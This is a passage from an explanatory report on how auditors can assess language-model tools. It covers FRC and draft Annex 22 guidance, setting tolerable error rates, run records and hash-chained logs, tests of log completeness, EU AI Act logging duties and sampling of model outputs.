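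The FRC also lists five kinds of deficiency in the output of language models. In the haulage agreement, which gives the customer control of six trucks, they might look like this:

- Hallucination: the model cites a clause that does not exist.
- Omission: it leaves out the haulier's right to swap the trucks.
- Distortion: it describes a right to swap trucks during repairs as a right to swap them at any time.
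- Faulty reasoning: it reports every clause correctly and draws the wrong conclusion.
- Inconsistency: it contradicts itself, or contradicts an earlier output without justification.

An auditor who checks only whether a system is deterministic will miss most of what can go wrong, because inconsistency is the only failure that involves variation between runs.

Firms can reduce the risk of deficient output through system design, certification (a formal check before release), staff training and rules on use, and human review. The FRC lets firms put more effort into some of these and less into others. Human review can be lighter if a tool does well in testing and staff know how to use it. It may need to be heavier if auditors write their own instructions, because central testing is then less representative of the output they will get.

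Auditors aim for "appropriate confidence" in the output, and how much is appropriate depends on how they will use it. The FRC allows a tool that makes more errors than the alternative if using it still leaves a lower overall risk of a wrong audit opinion. For example, a person who reads 200 of 12,000 contracts may make fewer mistakes per contract than a model that reads them all, but will miss any problems in the other 11,800.

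The FRC leaves nearly all of these decisions to professional judgement and sets no numerical limits. The guidance can therefore be used for very different tools, but two firms could certify the same tool with quite different error rates.

### Certifying a tool for one use

UK audit firms must have a quality management system that gives reasonable assurance that their audits meet professional standards. Many firms therefore certify software before audit teams may use it. For AI, the FRC assumes that a firm certifies a tool for a particular use. If a firm has certified a tool for finding leases, it would have to do further work before using it to find penalty clauses. A firm can define the use more broadly, but then it has to do more work to reach the same level of assurance.

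Certification usually has three parts:

1. The firm evaluates the inputs. It can check prewritten instructions and reference documents, but usually not the model's training data, which suppliers may not share. It cannot check in advance what an auditor will type.
2. The firm evaluates how the system fits together and, where it can, the logic of each component. It cannot do this for the inside of a purchased model.
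3. The firm tests the outputs on ordinary cases, unusual cases, a diverse range of cases, and cases that target known weaknesses such as overconfidence.

The gaps in the first two parts do not rule a tool out, but they make the output tests more important. The FRC expects many of these tests to be qualitative and suggests scoring them against structured criteria. A supplier may offer an outside assurance report, but the firm may still test the tool for its own use. Some firms first release a tool to a few teams, which often also carry out the older procedure in full. Certification can lapse, for instance when an update materially changes the tool's performance.

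### Two examples from the FRC

In the FRC's first example, a tool summarises a company's board minutes to help the auditor spot risks. The tool first divides the minutes into numbered passages so that the model can cite them. The model then summarises each meeting, looks for themes across meetings, and combines the results. It is instructed to include any matter of uncertain relevance.

The auditor still reads the minutes. The summary highlights certain passages, and the auditor looks more closely at any that affect the risk assessment or don't fit what the auditor knows about the company. The hypothetical firm considered building a more complex system that might have made this reading unnecessary, but decided that current models might not be consistent enough and that reading the minutes was a more efficient way to get the confidence it needed. Because the auditor reads the minutes, the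 firm can certify the tool with more deficiencies than it would otherwise accept.

Reading the minutes as well as the AI system's summary is a strong safeguard, though not a completely independent one, because an auditor who reads the summary first may skim the passages it left out. Reading the minutes first would avoid this, but the summary would then be much less useful for deciding where to look.

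In the second example, a tool chooses which customer contracts the auditor will test for errors in revenue. The tool's model extracts signs of risk from every contract. Some are plain facts, such as a refund clause or a long contract term, while others need judgement, such as whether control of the goods passes to the customer gradually. An ordinary calculation then turns the signs into a risk score, and the auditor tests every contract that scores above a threshold.

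Nobody checks the classification of each contract. The audit team considers whether the overall result fits its understanding of the company, and the tool refers contracts to a person when the model is unsure. The firm therefore relies much more on certification, in which it tests each instruction separately and then the whole tool. The test contracts come from different industries and use different terminology, and some are deliberately ambiguous to check whether the tool refers them to a person.

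To decide how well the tool must pick out risky contracts, the firm starts with the assurance it needs about revenue. It subtracts the assurance that other procedures provide and considers how thoroughly auditors will test the selected contracts. If the model extracts information less accurately than hoped, the firm can lower the threshold so that auditors test more contracts.

A fixed calculation can still give different results if the model's answers vary between runs. Suppose the threshold for testing a contract is 4, a refund clause scores 2 and gradual transfer of control scores 3. A contract with both features scores 5, so the auditor tests it. If the model does not identify the gradual transfer in another run, the contract scores 2 and drops out of the sample.

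The FRC considers performance in certification tests a good proxy for performance in use, since nobody reviews each contract. That holds only if the test contracts resemble the client's. In the example, auditors test only contracts above the threshold and stay alert for hints that the tool missed others, so they have little direct evidence about those below it. Testing a random sample from below the threshold would provide it. The contracts that the lease finder marked "no" need the same check.

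### The argument that a record must fix the outcome

The strict position starts from the person who may have to examine a decision later. *Why Probabilistic Artificial Intelligence Cannot Be Audit Grade* (2026), a paper on the research repository Zenodo, argues as follows:

1. A court, regulator or auditor may need to examine one particular decision, using only information that existed when someone made it.
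2. To verify the decision, the examiner must be able to reproduce it from the preserved record.
3. If the same record can lead to different outcomes, the examiner cannot reliably do so.
4. The record must therefore determine the outcome uniquely, a requirement the paper calls "record-determinism".

Once the record is fixed, one outcome must have a probability of 1. A model that would answer "yes" to the same contract two times in three does not meet this requirement.

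Randomness is acceptable under the paper's standard if the record captures every source of it. A company that runs its own model could meet that standard by storing the full input and the random seed, and by keeping software that always adds numbers in the same order. A customer of a hosted model usually could not, because it has no record of the server's load. The argument therefore excludes many ways of running language models, but not all of them.

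Record-determinism, which means that a repeated run always gives the original output, has two benefits. A mismatch shows that someone altered the record or the system. Record-determinism also helps ensure equal treatment, since a person whose loan application failed has reason to object if the same file would have succeeded on another run.

The second step is the weak one, because an auditor who has the stored contract can verify the answer without reproducing it. The paper also separates audits that replay individual decisions from the statistical audits common in science and finance. An auditor checking whether total lease liabilities are roughly right is doing a statistical audit, for which the argument does not require a replay.

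A related paper, *The Incompatibility of Probabilistic Inference and Authority*, argues against giving such systems the power to decide, because a system built to estimate likelihoods cannot reliably enforce permissions, refuse requests or stop safely when something goes wrong. It argues that better data, monitoring and audits cannot fix this. A company could respond by letting the model propose and having a person or a fixed rule decide. But if an employee approves 12,000 proposals without reading the contracts, the model is in effect still making the decisions.

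### Draft Annex 22 on medicine manufacturing

Draft European rules on AI in medicine factories take a similar position. The rules are a planned annex to the EU's guidelines on good manufacturing practice (GMP). The European Commission and the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), an association of inspection authorities, consulted on the annex together in 2025.

PIC/S's draft *Annex 22* covers critical applications, which directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It allows trained models that do not keep learning during use and that give identical outputs for identical inputs. It states that models that might give different outputs "should not be used in critical GMP applications", and repeats this for generative AI and large language models. Manufacturers could use these models in non-critical applications if qualified staff take responsibility for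 checking that the outputs are suitable.

This text may well change. According to a European Medicines Agency meeting summary (EMA, 2026), the consultation drew about 1,300 comments, and industry groups asked for language models to be allowed in critical applications under a robust risk-based framework. The agency held a workshop to consider this on 30 June and 1 July 2026. One question listed on the event page, EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, is whether some critical decisions are beyond any combination of safeguards and human oversight. In an interview with the trade publication Cell & Gene (2026), an interviewee named Cuddy said the drafters' main task was to decide whether the rule should depend on a model's effect on the product instead of on whether the model is deterministic. The annex was still a draft on 4 November 2026, and EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026) of a June meeting give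 early 2027 as the expected publication date.

Under the draft, manufacturers would have to test even a deterministic model on data that represent the whole intended use, with enough items in each subgroup for statistical confidence. An expert in the process would approve the pass marks beforehand, and these would have to be at least as high as the performance of the process the model replaces. A tester could apply the same requirements to a language model by using repeated runs. The draft would exclude language models by name, even one that gave identical outputs and so met its definition of a deterministic model. The best argument for requiring determinism is that when a deterministic model gives a new answer to an old test item, the manufacturer knows that something in the system has changed.

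The draft also lets manufacturers test a model less if a person makes the final decision, but they must then monitor that person's training and consistency. The consultant Sachin Bhandari describes why such review can fail in *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* (Pharmaceutical Online, November 2026). A client's AI tool rated the seriousness of production incidents. Staff approved every rating, and each looked plausible on its own, but comparing months of results showed that one site never received a "high". The tool had been trained on data from a site that made sterile products and was now rating incidents at a packaging site, where the words it looked for did not occur.

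### Whether the strict argument also rules out human judgement

Human decisions, such as the credit manager's on a borderline loan, do not satisfy record-determinism either. If auditors could examine only decisions whose records fixed the outcome, they could not examine most decisions that people make. Medicine factories also rely on people who inspect products by eye. Pharmaceutical Online's *Controls For Retrieval-Augmented Generation In GxP* uses this example to argue that validation teams already know how to handle inherent variability and can apply the same principles to AI.

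In defence of the strict position, KMWorld's *The Deterministic Delusion* accepts that human work is messy but denies that this makes probabilistic payroll acceptable. The argument is persuasive for payroll, where a fixed rule gives the right answer and letting the result vary gains nothing. It has little bearing on the haulage agreement, for which nobody has a complete rule.

People misremember their reasons for decisions, and a company can make a named employee responsible for each model output it accepts. Both facts weaken another possible reply, that a person can explain a decision under questioning and take responsibility for it, while a model questioned later merely generates new text. Defenders could also argue that one model can repeat the same mistake in thousands of files, whereas a credit manager's colleagues may not share that manager's blind spot. This is a good reason to test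 models more heavily than people, but a deterministic model is at least as likely to repeat a mistake.

Taken literally, the strict argument excludes too much, because it also excludes people. To exempt them, its defenders need a criterion other than determinism, such as accountability. The argument is strongest for decisions about individuals that an explicit rule could settle, such as whether an applicant meets a published income limit. There, an organisation that uses a model whose answers vary gives up equal treatment for little benefit.

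### Having a model write a fixed program

For tasks like these, a company can have the model write a program once and then use the program without the model. The FRC recommends something similar for calculations: because language models are often weak at arithmetic, the model writes code and a computational tool runs it. But if the model writes new code for every request, the code itself may vary. To get a fixed program, the company has to save the code and stop asking for more:

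1. An employee describes the rule and the model writes the program.
2. Someone who understands the rule reads the program, including what it does when information is missing.
3. A tester runs it on items whose answers the tester worked out independently, with at least one for each path through the program.
4. The company locks the approved version and puts later changes through its normal approval process.

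The auditor can then test the program like any other software. Suppose it calculates the present value of future lease payments. For payments of 10,000 at the end of each of the next three years, at 5% interest, the answer is 10,000/1.05 + 10,000/1.05² + 10,000/1.05³, or 27,232. If the program gives that figure, the auditor can extend the result to other leases of the same type, as with the lender's interest program.

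An error in the program affects every item of the same type, but one well-chosen test can reveal it and one correction can fix it. The tests should not come from the model that wrote the program, because the same misunderstanding of the rule could then appear in both.

The approach suits tasks where someone can write out the whole rule and the inputs are already in orderly fields, such as matching invoices to orders, checking approval limits or finding overdue payments. It does not suit the search for leases, because a program that looks for the word "lease" would miss the haulage agreement and pick up contracts that state they are not leases.

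Such tasks can be split between the model and a fixed program. The model could read each contract and answer a few factual questions, such as whether it names specific trucks and whether the haulier has a real right to swap them, and the program could apply the accounting rule to the answers. The conclusion would then vary only if the model's answers did. An auditor could also check an answer such as "no right to swap" against the contract far more quickly than an unexplained conclusion that the contract contains a lease.

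### What the international guides add

The international standard-setter, the IAASB, has so far given firms concepts for assessing AI tools but no new rules. The first of its four guides came out on 11 November 2026. According to the IAASB's *Technology Quality Management Guide Series*, Guide 1 explains what an AI-enabled tool is and the stages of its life cycle. It also separates the firm's responsibilities from those of the team on a particular audit, and sets out what firms should consider when identifying and assessing risks to quality. For a lease finder, this suggests that the firm decides whether the tool is good enough for any audit, and the team decides whether it suits this client's contracts.

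The guides are non-authoritative and add no requirements to the existing quality management standards, so they cannot require a firm to adopt a particular error rate. Earlier in the year, the IAASB (2026) said it preferred this kind of guidance because it can be updated as technology changes, and listed tool certification among the themes to address. The guide on quality management before deployment, where certification would belong, has not been published yet.

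The American Institute of CPAs, the professional body for American auditors, has a practice aid that covers AI systems used by the audited company. According to *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors* (Bacudo, 2026), the practice aid advises auditors to find out early how far a company relies on AI in its financial reporting, including indirectly through other departments. It also discusses how the difference between AI and standard automation may affect the auditor's assessment of risk.

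### Setting the tolerable error rate

Since none of this guidance supplies a number, the auditor has to derive one from the harm that errors could do and the other checks that would catch them. A simple formula is:

tolerable error rate = acceptable total harm ÷ (number of outputs × average harm per error × share of errors that other checks miss)

For the supplier contracts, the auditor could proceed as follows:

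1. **Choose the error that matters.** Here it is a missed lease among the 10,800 contracts marked "no". Wrong "yes" answers need a separate limit, which can be higher because staff are more likely to notice them.
2. **Remove items where one error would be too costly.** Someone reads the 300 largest contracts marked "no", including any for an office tower, which leaves 10,500.
3. **Estimate the harm per error.** From leases already in the register, the auditor estimates that a missed one among the remaining contracts would leave out a liability of £20,000 on average. If the model might miss larger leases more often, the estimate should be higher.
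4. **Set the acceptable total.** The auditor decides that the accounts could bear £2 million of missing lease liabilities, after leaving room for errors elsewhere.
5. **Allow for other checks.** The company may also review regular payments to suppliers, which would reveal some missed leases. The auditor counts this only as far as there is evidence that it works.

If no other check catches anything, the tolerable rate is 2,000,000 ÷ (10,500 × 20,000 × 1), or just under 1%. The other checks make a large difference:

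| Missed leases that other checks catch | Tolerable error rate | Missed leases by the model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95% | 100 |
| Half | 1.9% | 200 |
| Four in five | 4.8% | 500 |

An auditor who overestimates how reliable the other checks are will therefore accept far too many errors. Auditors can easily make this mistake when reviewers see the model's answer before forming their own view, because automation bias may lead the reviewers to accept it.

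Overall accuracy can also mislead. If all 1,200 "yes" answers were right and the model missed 100 leases, it would have classified 99.2% of the contracts correctly but missed one lease in 13. Averages can hide a weak group too, as happened at the packaging site. If 400 of the contracts were for haulage and the model missed leases in 40 of them, the error rate for haulage would be 10%, but those errors would add only 0.4 percentage points to the overall rate. The auditor should set separate limits for groups that the model might handle differently.

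The auditor can then compare the limit with the performance of the process the model replaces. Under draft Annex 22, the model would have to do at least as well. The FRC's approach is more flexible, because a model that makes more mistakes per contract may still find more leases in total if it reads contracts that nobody read before. Even so, if staff used to read every contract and missed 0.5% of the leases, an auditor who accepts a higher miss rate from the model needs a good reason.

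The formula does not suit decisions where each error seriously harms someone, such as wrongly stopping a person's disability payments. Averaging such errors over thousands of correct decisions does not help the people affected, and no sample can prove that the error rate is zero. If a complete rule exists, the organisation can use a fixed program to apply it. Otherwise, a person should decide each case from the original documents.

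The auditor should set the limit before seeing any test results, then test a sample large enough to show whether the system meets it. If it doesn't, the organisation can restrict the system to contracts it handles well, add another check, or go back to reading the contracts.

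## Securing a record of each run

To test whether a system's past answers stay within the tolerable error rate, auditors need those answers and enough information to see how the system produced each one. Both should be in the run record, which is what the company stored about a run at the time. A company that stored little of this may offer to rerun the model instead.

### Why a later run is no substitute

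Suppose the model marked the haulage agreement "no" in May, the company kept only that verdict, and an auditor asks about it the following February. Staff repeat the request ten times and get "yes" every time. These ten answers are evidence about the system in February. More runs would not show whether, in May, the supplier was running a different model, the search missed the master agreement, or a clerk typed the wrong verdict into the register.

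Recording a run's settings only partly helps an auditor repeat it. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta-STPA, a tool that uses language models to list hazards in engineered systems such as automatic brakes. The tool analysed its own design three times, with the temperature at zero. Gemini 2.5 Flash listed 128 unsafe actions every time. Claude Sonnet 4, whose supplier ignores the seed, listed 253 on average, with a standard deviation of about 17. Suppliers can also change a hosted model without notice, and although a full list of settings helps an auditor detect the change, it cannot restore the earlier model.

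Ozturk and Aydiner compared a smaller and a larger model, which their scoring program rated 8.0% and 8.8% correct. They later found that the program had counted some wrong answers as matches. They no longer had the original outputs and could not score them again, so they withdrew any conclusion about whether the larger model was better. New runs would not have shown whether the original answers were correct.

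Checks on a stored record should give the same result every time, even if the model's answer changes with each run. Ozturk and Aydiner tested this with two checking programs written in different programming languages. The programs agreed on all six checks for each of two artificial records. The test was tiny, and one organisation wrote both programs.

### What a run record needs

| Field | What to store | What an auditor cannot establish without it |
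|---|---|---|
| Run identity | A unique run number, the time, the user and the contract | Which output belongs to which contract, and whether someone ran the same contract twice |
| Full prompt | The user's request, any earlier conversation, and the standing instructions that users do not see | What the model was asked, including which definition of "lease" it was told to apply |
| Retrieved passages | The exact text that reached the model, with each document's name and version | Whether a wrong answer came from a failed search or from misreading the right clause |
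| Model identifier | The exact version that the supplier reported, as well as the name the company requested | Whether the model that gave the answer is the one that somebody tested |
| Settings | Temperature, seed, length limit and the tools available | Whether a change of settings explains a change in the answers |
| Tool calls and results | Each call, the details passed to the tool, and what came back | Whether the model or the tool introduced an error, and what an agent changed in other systems |
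| Output | The complete original text, including error messages and answers that were cut short | What the model answered, and so how often it was wrong |
| Human edits and approvals | The text before and after, who changed or accepted it, when and why | Whether human review caught any errors, and who took responsibility |

A list of retrieved documents is not enough, because the system may have cut the key clause before the model received the text, and the output may not show this. Rahman (2026), in *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation*, tested the model GLM-5.2 on 60 cases based on consumer finance complaints, first with clean evidence and then with evidence that was compressed, partly missing or contradictory. In all nine comparisons, the model's success rate fell when the evidence got worse, while the share of outputs in the correct format tended to rise. The success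 rates are rough because they depended partly on the model's own judgement of validity. Still, a correctly formatted "no" does not show that the model saw the whole contract.

Companies often leave human decisions out of the log. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough when people and AI share the work. It proposes also recording when a person exercised oversight, any repairs after a misunderstanding, and who was responsible for the final decision. Recording the time of each decision can also help auditors spot cursory reviews. An employee who approved 400 contracts in 20 minutes spent an average of three seconds on each and almost certainly didn't read them.

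A record should explain any empty field. A blank list of retrieved passages, for example, may mean that the search found nothing or that the logging failed. Ozturk and Aydiner's specification for records therefore requires software to mark a measurement as unavailable and give a reason, instead of entering a zero or a default score.

### How a hash chain reveals changes

The company usually controls its own run records, so an auditor needs to know whether anyone altered them after the run. A common safeguard uses hashes, which are short codes that a program calculates from data. The same data always gives the same hash, and even a tiny change gives a different one. SHA-256, a widely used method, produces a 64-character hash, and the only way to recover the data from it is to guess the data and check whether the hash matches.

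In a hash chain, each entry's hash depends on the entry and the previous entry's hash. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) uses SHA-256 for this and starts the chain from a fixed value.

A simplified version with three-digit hashes shows the principle. Each entry's code is the contract number followed by 1 for "yes" or 0 for "no". The starting hash is 500. For each entry, the program multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the code and keeps the last three digits to get the new hash.

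| Entry | Code | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract 101, yes | 1011 | 500 × 7 + 1011 = 4511 | 511 |
| Contract 102, no | 1020 | 511 × 7 + 1020 = 4597 | 597 |
| Contract 103, no | 1030 | 597 × 7 + 1030 = 5209 | 209 |

Now suppose someone wants to hide the lease in contract 101:

1. The person changes "yes" to "no", so the code becomes 1010. When the auditor recalculates the hash, the result is 510, which does not match the stored 511.
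2. The person replaces 511 with 510. The next entry now gives 510 × 7 + 1020 = 4590, or 590, which does not match 597.
3. The person replaces 597 with 590. The last entry then gives 590 × 7 + 1030 = 5160, or 160, which does not match 209.
4. The person replaces 209 with 160. All three entries now fit together, and recalculating the chain reveals nothing.

The auditor can still catch this with a copy of the original final hash, 209, kept somewhere the person could not reach. The company could send the latest hash to the auditor every day or submit it to an outside timestamping service, an option that Ojewale and colleagues also suggest. The outside copy also helps detect deletions. If someone removes contract 103 from the end of the log, the other two entries still fit together, so the chain alone would not show that anything is missing.

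A match between the chain and the outside copy proves that nobody altered the entries after the company sent the copy. It does not prove that the company logged every run, or that the entries were true when the software wrote them. If the logging software was off for a weekend, the chain continues on Monday with no visible gap. The chain also preserves any false entry the software wrote, such as one that records the wrong model version.

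### Testing whether the log is complete

To find missing runs, the auditor compares the log with something that does not depend on it. For the 12,000 supplier contracts, several comparisons are possible:

- From the contracts to the log: does every contract have a run?
- From the lease register to the log: does every entry and every exclusion trace back to a recorded answer?
- From the log to the register: did every "yes" arrive there, or does an approved change explain why not?
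- From the supplier's bill or usage report to the log: do the numbers of calls agree?

Suppose the log shows 12,000 runs with one call each, plus 150 calls that the system repeated after errors, or 12,150 in total. The supplier's usage report shows 12,690. The 540 extra calls could be tests, or another department's work on the same account. Or someone could have repeated runs until the answer suited them and kept only the last one. If the model answers "no" to a borderline contract one time in four, a clerk who wants a "no" and tries up to five times has a 76% chance of getting it (1 − 0.75⁵). Every remaining record would be genuine, but the selection would make the model look more favourable to the company than it is.

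The auditor should match individual run numbers where possible, because a missing run and a duplicate cancel out in a total. If the supplier provides only totals, the auditor should compare those. Token counts give another total to compare if the log includes them for each call, as Meta-STPA's does.

Even a few missing runs can change an auditor's conclusion. Rahman planned 720 model calls and kept a separate list of them, but the results file held only 713. Someone with only that file could not have known that seven were missing. If all seven were errors, they alone would make up 0.97% of the 720 runs, slightly more than the entire 0.95% tolerable error rate in the lease example.

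Auditors can also test the logging directly by submitting a few requests of their own and looking for them in the log. They cancel one request halfway and send at least one through each route that staff can use. They test every route because a logging program may cover only some of them. In *LEDGER*, Kim, Miao and Liu (2026) found that the live event notifications from the coding agent they recorded might not cover every tool, so they relied on a copy of the full session transcript for completeness. Their program also flags transcript entries that are missing or that it does not recognise.

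These tests show only that logging works now. For earlier months, the auditor needs the history of changes to the logging settings, along with the matching described above.

### Three logging designs from 2026

The papers on Meta-STPA, LEDGER and audit trails each describe working software, but none reports a trial with practising auditors. They show that such records are technically feasible, but not whether auditors would find errors faster or more often with them.

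Ojewale and colleagues designed a log for the whole life of a model, from its training data to incidents after release. Small programs called emitters automatically add events such as a new deployment or a change to a prompt. People add others, including approvals, waivers of a normal control, and formal statements, such as a statement that the company holds a licence for its data. All events use the same identifiers, so an auditor can extract the history of one deployment in date order. For the lease finder, that history would show which version was live in May and who approved it.

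The researchers built a small version in Python that recalculates the hash chain and reports the first entry that doesn't match. For individual requests, it stores only hashes, response times and at most a short preview, so an auditor could not read the full answer on the haulage agreement from this log. Ojewale and colleagues discuss two invented cases, a bank's mortgage assistant and a program that drafts doctors' notes, and leave studies with auditors to future research. They also note that a log shows the order of events but not that one caused another.

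LEDGER deals with agents, whose records can be too long to read in full. It keeps an unchanged copy of the session, then uses a model to group the entries into steps and connect them with labels such as "uses", "produces", "checked by" and "supports". A reviewer can start from a conclusion and follow the connections back to the files and commands behind it.

Kim and colleagues tried it on two sessions with OpenAI's coding agent Codex. In one, the agent added a function to NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. The finished code looked like a single piece of work, but the graph showed that the agent wrote a first version that passed its tests, then looked at how the library handles missing points in a network, and then added a safeguard and another test. This let the reviewer see which test covered which part of the code. In the other session, the graph connected a report on air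 pollution to the source data and to a script that had failed before the agent repaired it.

The copied entries are better evidence than the connections, because the connections are a model's interpretation and, as Kim and colleagues warn, can be incomplete, unstable or wrong. An auditor could use the graph to find relevant entries quickly but should base conclusions on the entries themselves.

Meta-STPA records each run in two files that would suit many ordinary systems. The one-page run manifest lists the software version, model, temperature, seed and exact command, with hashes of the system description and the standing instructions. The call log has a line for every request to a model, with the time, settings, token counts, any error, and hashes of the prompt and response. If an engineer overrides a failed check to release a report, the manifest also includes the engineer's written reason.

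Neither file includes the full prompts and responses unless users switch on full-text logging. Tetteh and colleagues tested how different instructions affected the tool's output, but they had no independent scores from safety engineers. They also did not test whether a reviewer could reconstruct a disputed run from the files.

### Logging duties in the European Union and Australia

The EU's AI Act requires logs only for high-risk systems. These include systems for listed uses, such as screening job applicants (Annex III), and systems that form part of regulated products, such as medical devices (Annex I). A lease finder would not normally count as high-risk, so the company's auditor would have to ask for records on other grounds.

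The text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its release, and monitor its use. The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. These are the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. For other systems, the article does not mention prompts, retrieved passages or model versions. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* suggests ways to meet the general requirement, including a log of each output, identifiers for datasets, and a unique run number for reconstructing how developers built the model.

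Two other articles govern log retention. Article 19, as set out in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19*, covers providers, the organisations that develop a system or put their name on it. The European Commission's *Article 26* covers deployers, the organisations that use it. Both must keep the logs they control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance keep the logs with the records that financial services law already requires.

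Keeping logs for six months may not be long enough for an annual audit. A company could delete January's logs in August, but the auditor of that year's accounts may not test the system until the following February. Auditors who expect to need the logs should agree on a longer retention period before the year begins.

In July 2026 the European Union postponed these duties through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amends the AI Act. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to the products in Annex I. Systems on the market or in use before the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If an auditor finds no log in 2027, the gap in the evidence may therefore be serious without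 being a breach of the Act.

Australia's standard for government agencies covers changes to the system in more detail. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 4* requires agencies to make their AI systems auditable from end to end. It lists what this "may include", so agencies have some discretion. The examples include recording the system version and every modification, with who made it, on what authority and why. They also include switching the capture of inputs and outputs on or off. An agency that switches capture off could still show who changed a prompt, but an auditor could not examine the system's answers to a particular citizen. The statement sets no retention period.

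### Privacy, confidentiality and cost

A full run record can contain a lot of sensitive information. Supplier contracts include prices and people's names, and tool results may include bank details. Records of every edit and approval also let managers watch how fast their staff work. Ojewale and colleagues recommend logging as little personal content as possible and warn against using logs as an excuse for surveillance. The AI Act's logging duties do not override EU data protection law, so a company still has to justify keeping personal data and delete it when the law requires.

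Storing only hashes protects confidentiality but removes much of the evidence. An auditor who has the original contract can hash it and confirm that the model received exactly that text, but if the original is gone, its contents can't be recovered from the hash. If a single hash covers the whole prompt and doesn't match, the auditor can't tell whether someone changed the definition of a lease or added a space. Separate hashes for the instructions and each passage show which part differs.

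A hash can also reveal the original text if the text is easy to guess. When the only possible outputs are "yes" and "no", anyone can hash both words and see which one matches. The same guessing works for names and salaries. Adding a long random number to the text before hashing prevents this, as long as the company stores that number securely with the original text.

For most audits, it is better to keep the full text in a store that few people can open and the hashes in a separate log that more people can check. Ojewale and colleagues propose a similar split and suggest recording who looks at the evidence. If the company later has to delete one person's data, it can remove the text and its random number without breaking the chain. The log will still show that the text existed, and a deletion entry should give the reason for its removal.

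Storage cost depends mostly on volume. If each lease run contains about 60 kilobytes of text, roughly 10,000 words, all 12,000 runs take up about 720 megabytes, which fits easily on a laptop. A customer service system that handles a million requests of that size every day would produce about 22 terabytes a year. To reduce this, the company could store each repeated document once and refer to it by its hash, or keep full text only for high-risk decisions and a random sample of the rest. It must choose the sample without looking at the answers, or the record will be biased. Nobody will be able to reconstruct a disputed run whose full text was not kept.

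### Gaps that auditors are likely to find

Many logs list the documents a search found but don't keep their text. If someone has since amended the master agreement, an auditor who opens it today will see the wrong version. The auditor can look for the May version in the document system's history, but that won't show which passages reached the model. The auditor can then read the contract to judge whether the answer was right, but can't determine why the model gave it.

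Staff overwrite a prompt when they edit its template and save it under the same name. The log may list "lease check" as the prompt used in both March and May, although someone rewrote the definition of a lease in April. Old copies sometimes survive in the code's version history or in emails about the change. If the log includes a hash of the original prompt, the auditor can identify the wording the model received by hashing each surviving copy until one matches. Without a hash, the auditor has to rely on staff to say which wording was used.

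A log does not identify the model version if it contains only an alias, a general name such as "latest" that the supplier can point to a new version at any time. Two runs with the same alias may have used different models. Even a specific name may record only what the company requested. Meta-STPA, for example, sends requests through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many suppliers' models and may switch servers without telling them. The company should therefore save any version identifier returned with each answer. If it did not, the auditor can ask the supplier for the dates of its updates. Until the auditor has those dates, they should not assume that a test of today's model applies to last May's answers.

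## Sampling outputs and calculating the error rate

With a complete set of run records, an auditor can estimate how often the system was wrong by checking a sample of its outputs against the original documents. The calculation is simple, but the estimate will be misleading if the auditor samples from the wrong outputs or hasn't decided what counts as an error.

### Population, sampling unit and error

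The population is the full set of items the auditor wants to draw a conclusion about. For the lease finder, it is the 12,000 answers that the company used to prepare its lease register. It excludes demonstration runs, because the company chose the contracts and may have repeated the runs until they went well. It also excludes test cases from before release, because developers often pick them to be difficult.

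The population also has to contain the kind of error the auditor is looking for. The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the American standard on audit sampling, warns that auditors cannot find omitted items by sampling the recorded ones. An auditor who samples the lease register may find contracts that should not be there, but to find missed leases, the auditor has to sample the 10,800 contracts that the model marked "no". The FRC's *ISA (UK) 530* (2025), the British version of the international sampling standard, expects auditors to get evidence that the population is complete, which here means testing the log for missing runs.

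The sampling unit is the item the auditor draws and checks. For the contracts, it is the final answer on one contract. For an agent, it could be a whole run or one tool call, and the choice greatly affects the error rate. If an agent gets 5% of its tool calls wrong, makes 20 calls per run, and its errors are independent, about 64% of its runs contain at least one wrong call (1 − 0.95²⁰).

The definition of an error should include everything that matters for the purpose of the test and nothing else. In an example from the FRC, a company records a payment against the wrong customer. The total that customers owe is still right, so the auditor may not count this as an error when testing the total. Similarly, a correct "yes" that cites the wrong clause may not be an error if only the verdict enters the register, but it is an error if staff use the cited clause to calculate the payments. The auditor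 should write down the definition before checking any outputs, and should remember that whoever checks them can make mistakes too.

The British standard counts a sampled answer as an error if the contract behind it is missing and the auditor has no other way to check the answer. The American standard ordinarily does the same. Without this rule, a company could lower its measured error rate by losing the contracts that would show its answers were wrong.

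An error still counts if managers run the contract again and show that the model now gets it right. The FRC allows auditors to treat an error as an anomaly only in extremely rare circumstances, and only with a high degree of certainty that it does not represent the rest of the population. A correct second run is evidence that the error does represent the population, because it suggests that chance affected the first answer and could have affected the answers on other contracts in the same way.

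### Random, stratified and risk-targeted selection

In random selection, software picks the items, and each item has a known chance of selection. Auditors also use haphazard selection, in which a person picks items without following any system. The PCAOB accepts this method for getting a representative sample for tests of the figures. But each item's chance of selection is unknown, so the auditor cannot calculate how far the sample's error rate might be from the true rate.

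In stratified selection, the auditor divides the population into groups, called strata, and samples each one separately. The lease finder's "yes" and "no" answers are natural strata. If the supplier updated the model in June, the answers from before and after the update should also be separate strata, because one version may be much worse than the other.

Risk-targeted selection concentrates on the items most likely to be wrong, as in the FRC's example of a tool that gives each contract a risk score. It usually finds more errors for the same effort, but it does not give an error rate for the population. If 20 of the 100 riskiest contracts have wrong answers, the auditor has found 20 errors but learned little about the other 11,900 contracts.

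The auditor can combine random sampling with a focus on risk by putting the risky contracts in a separate stratum and sampling at random from both that stratum and the rest. The auditor can estimate the error rate only from contracts selected at random within known strata. The auditor can also review other contracts that look suspicious, but should leave them out of the calculation.

### How many outputs to check

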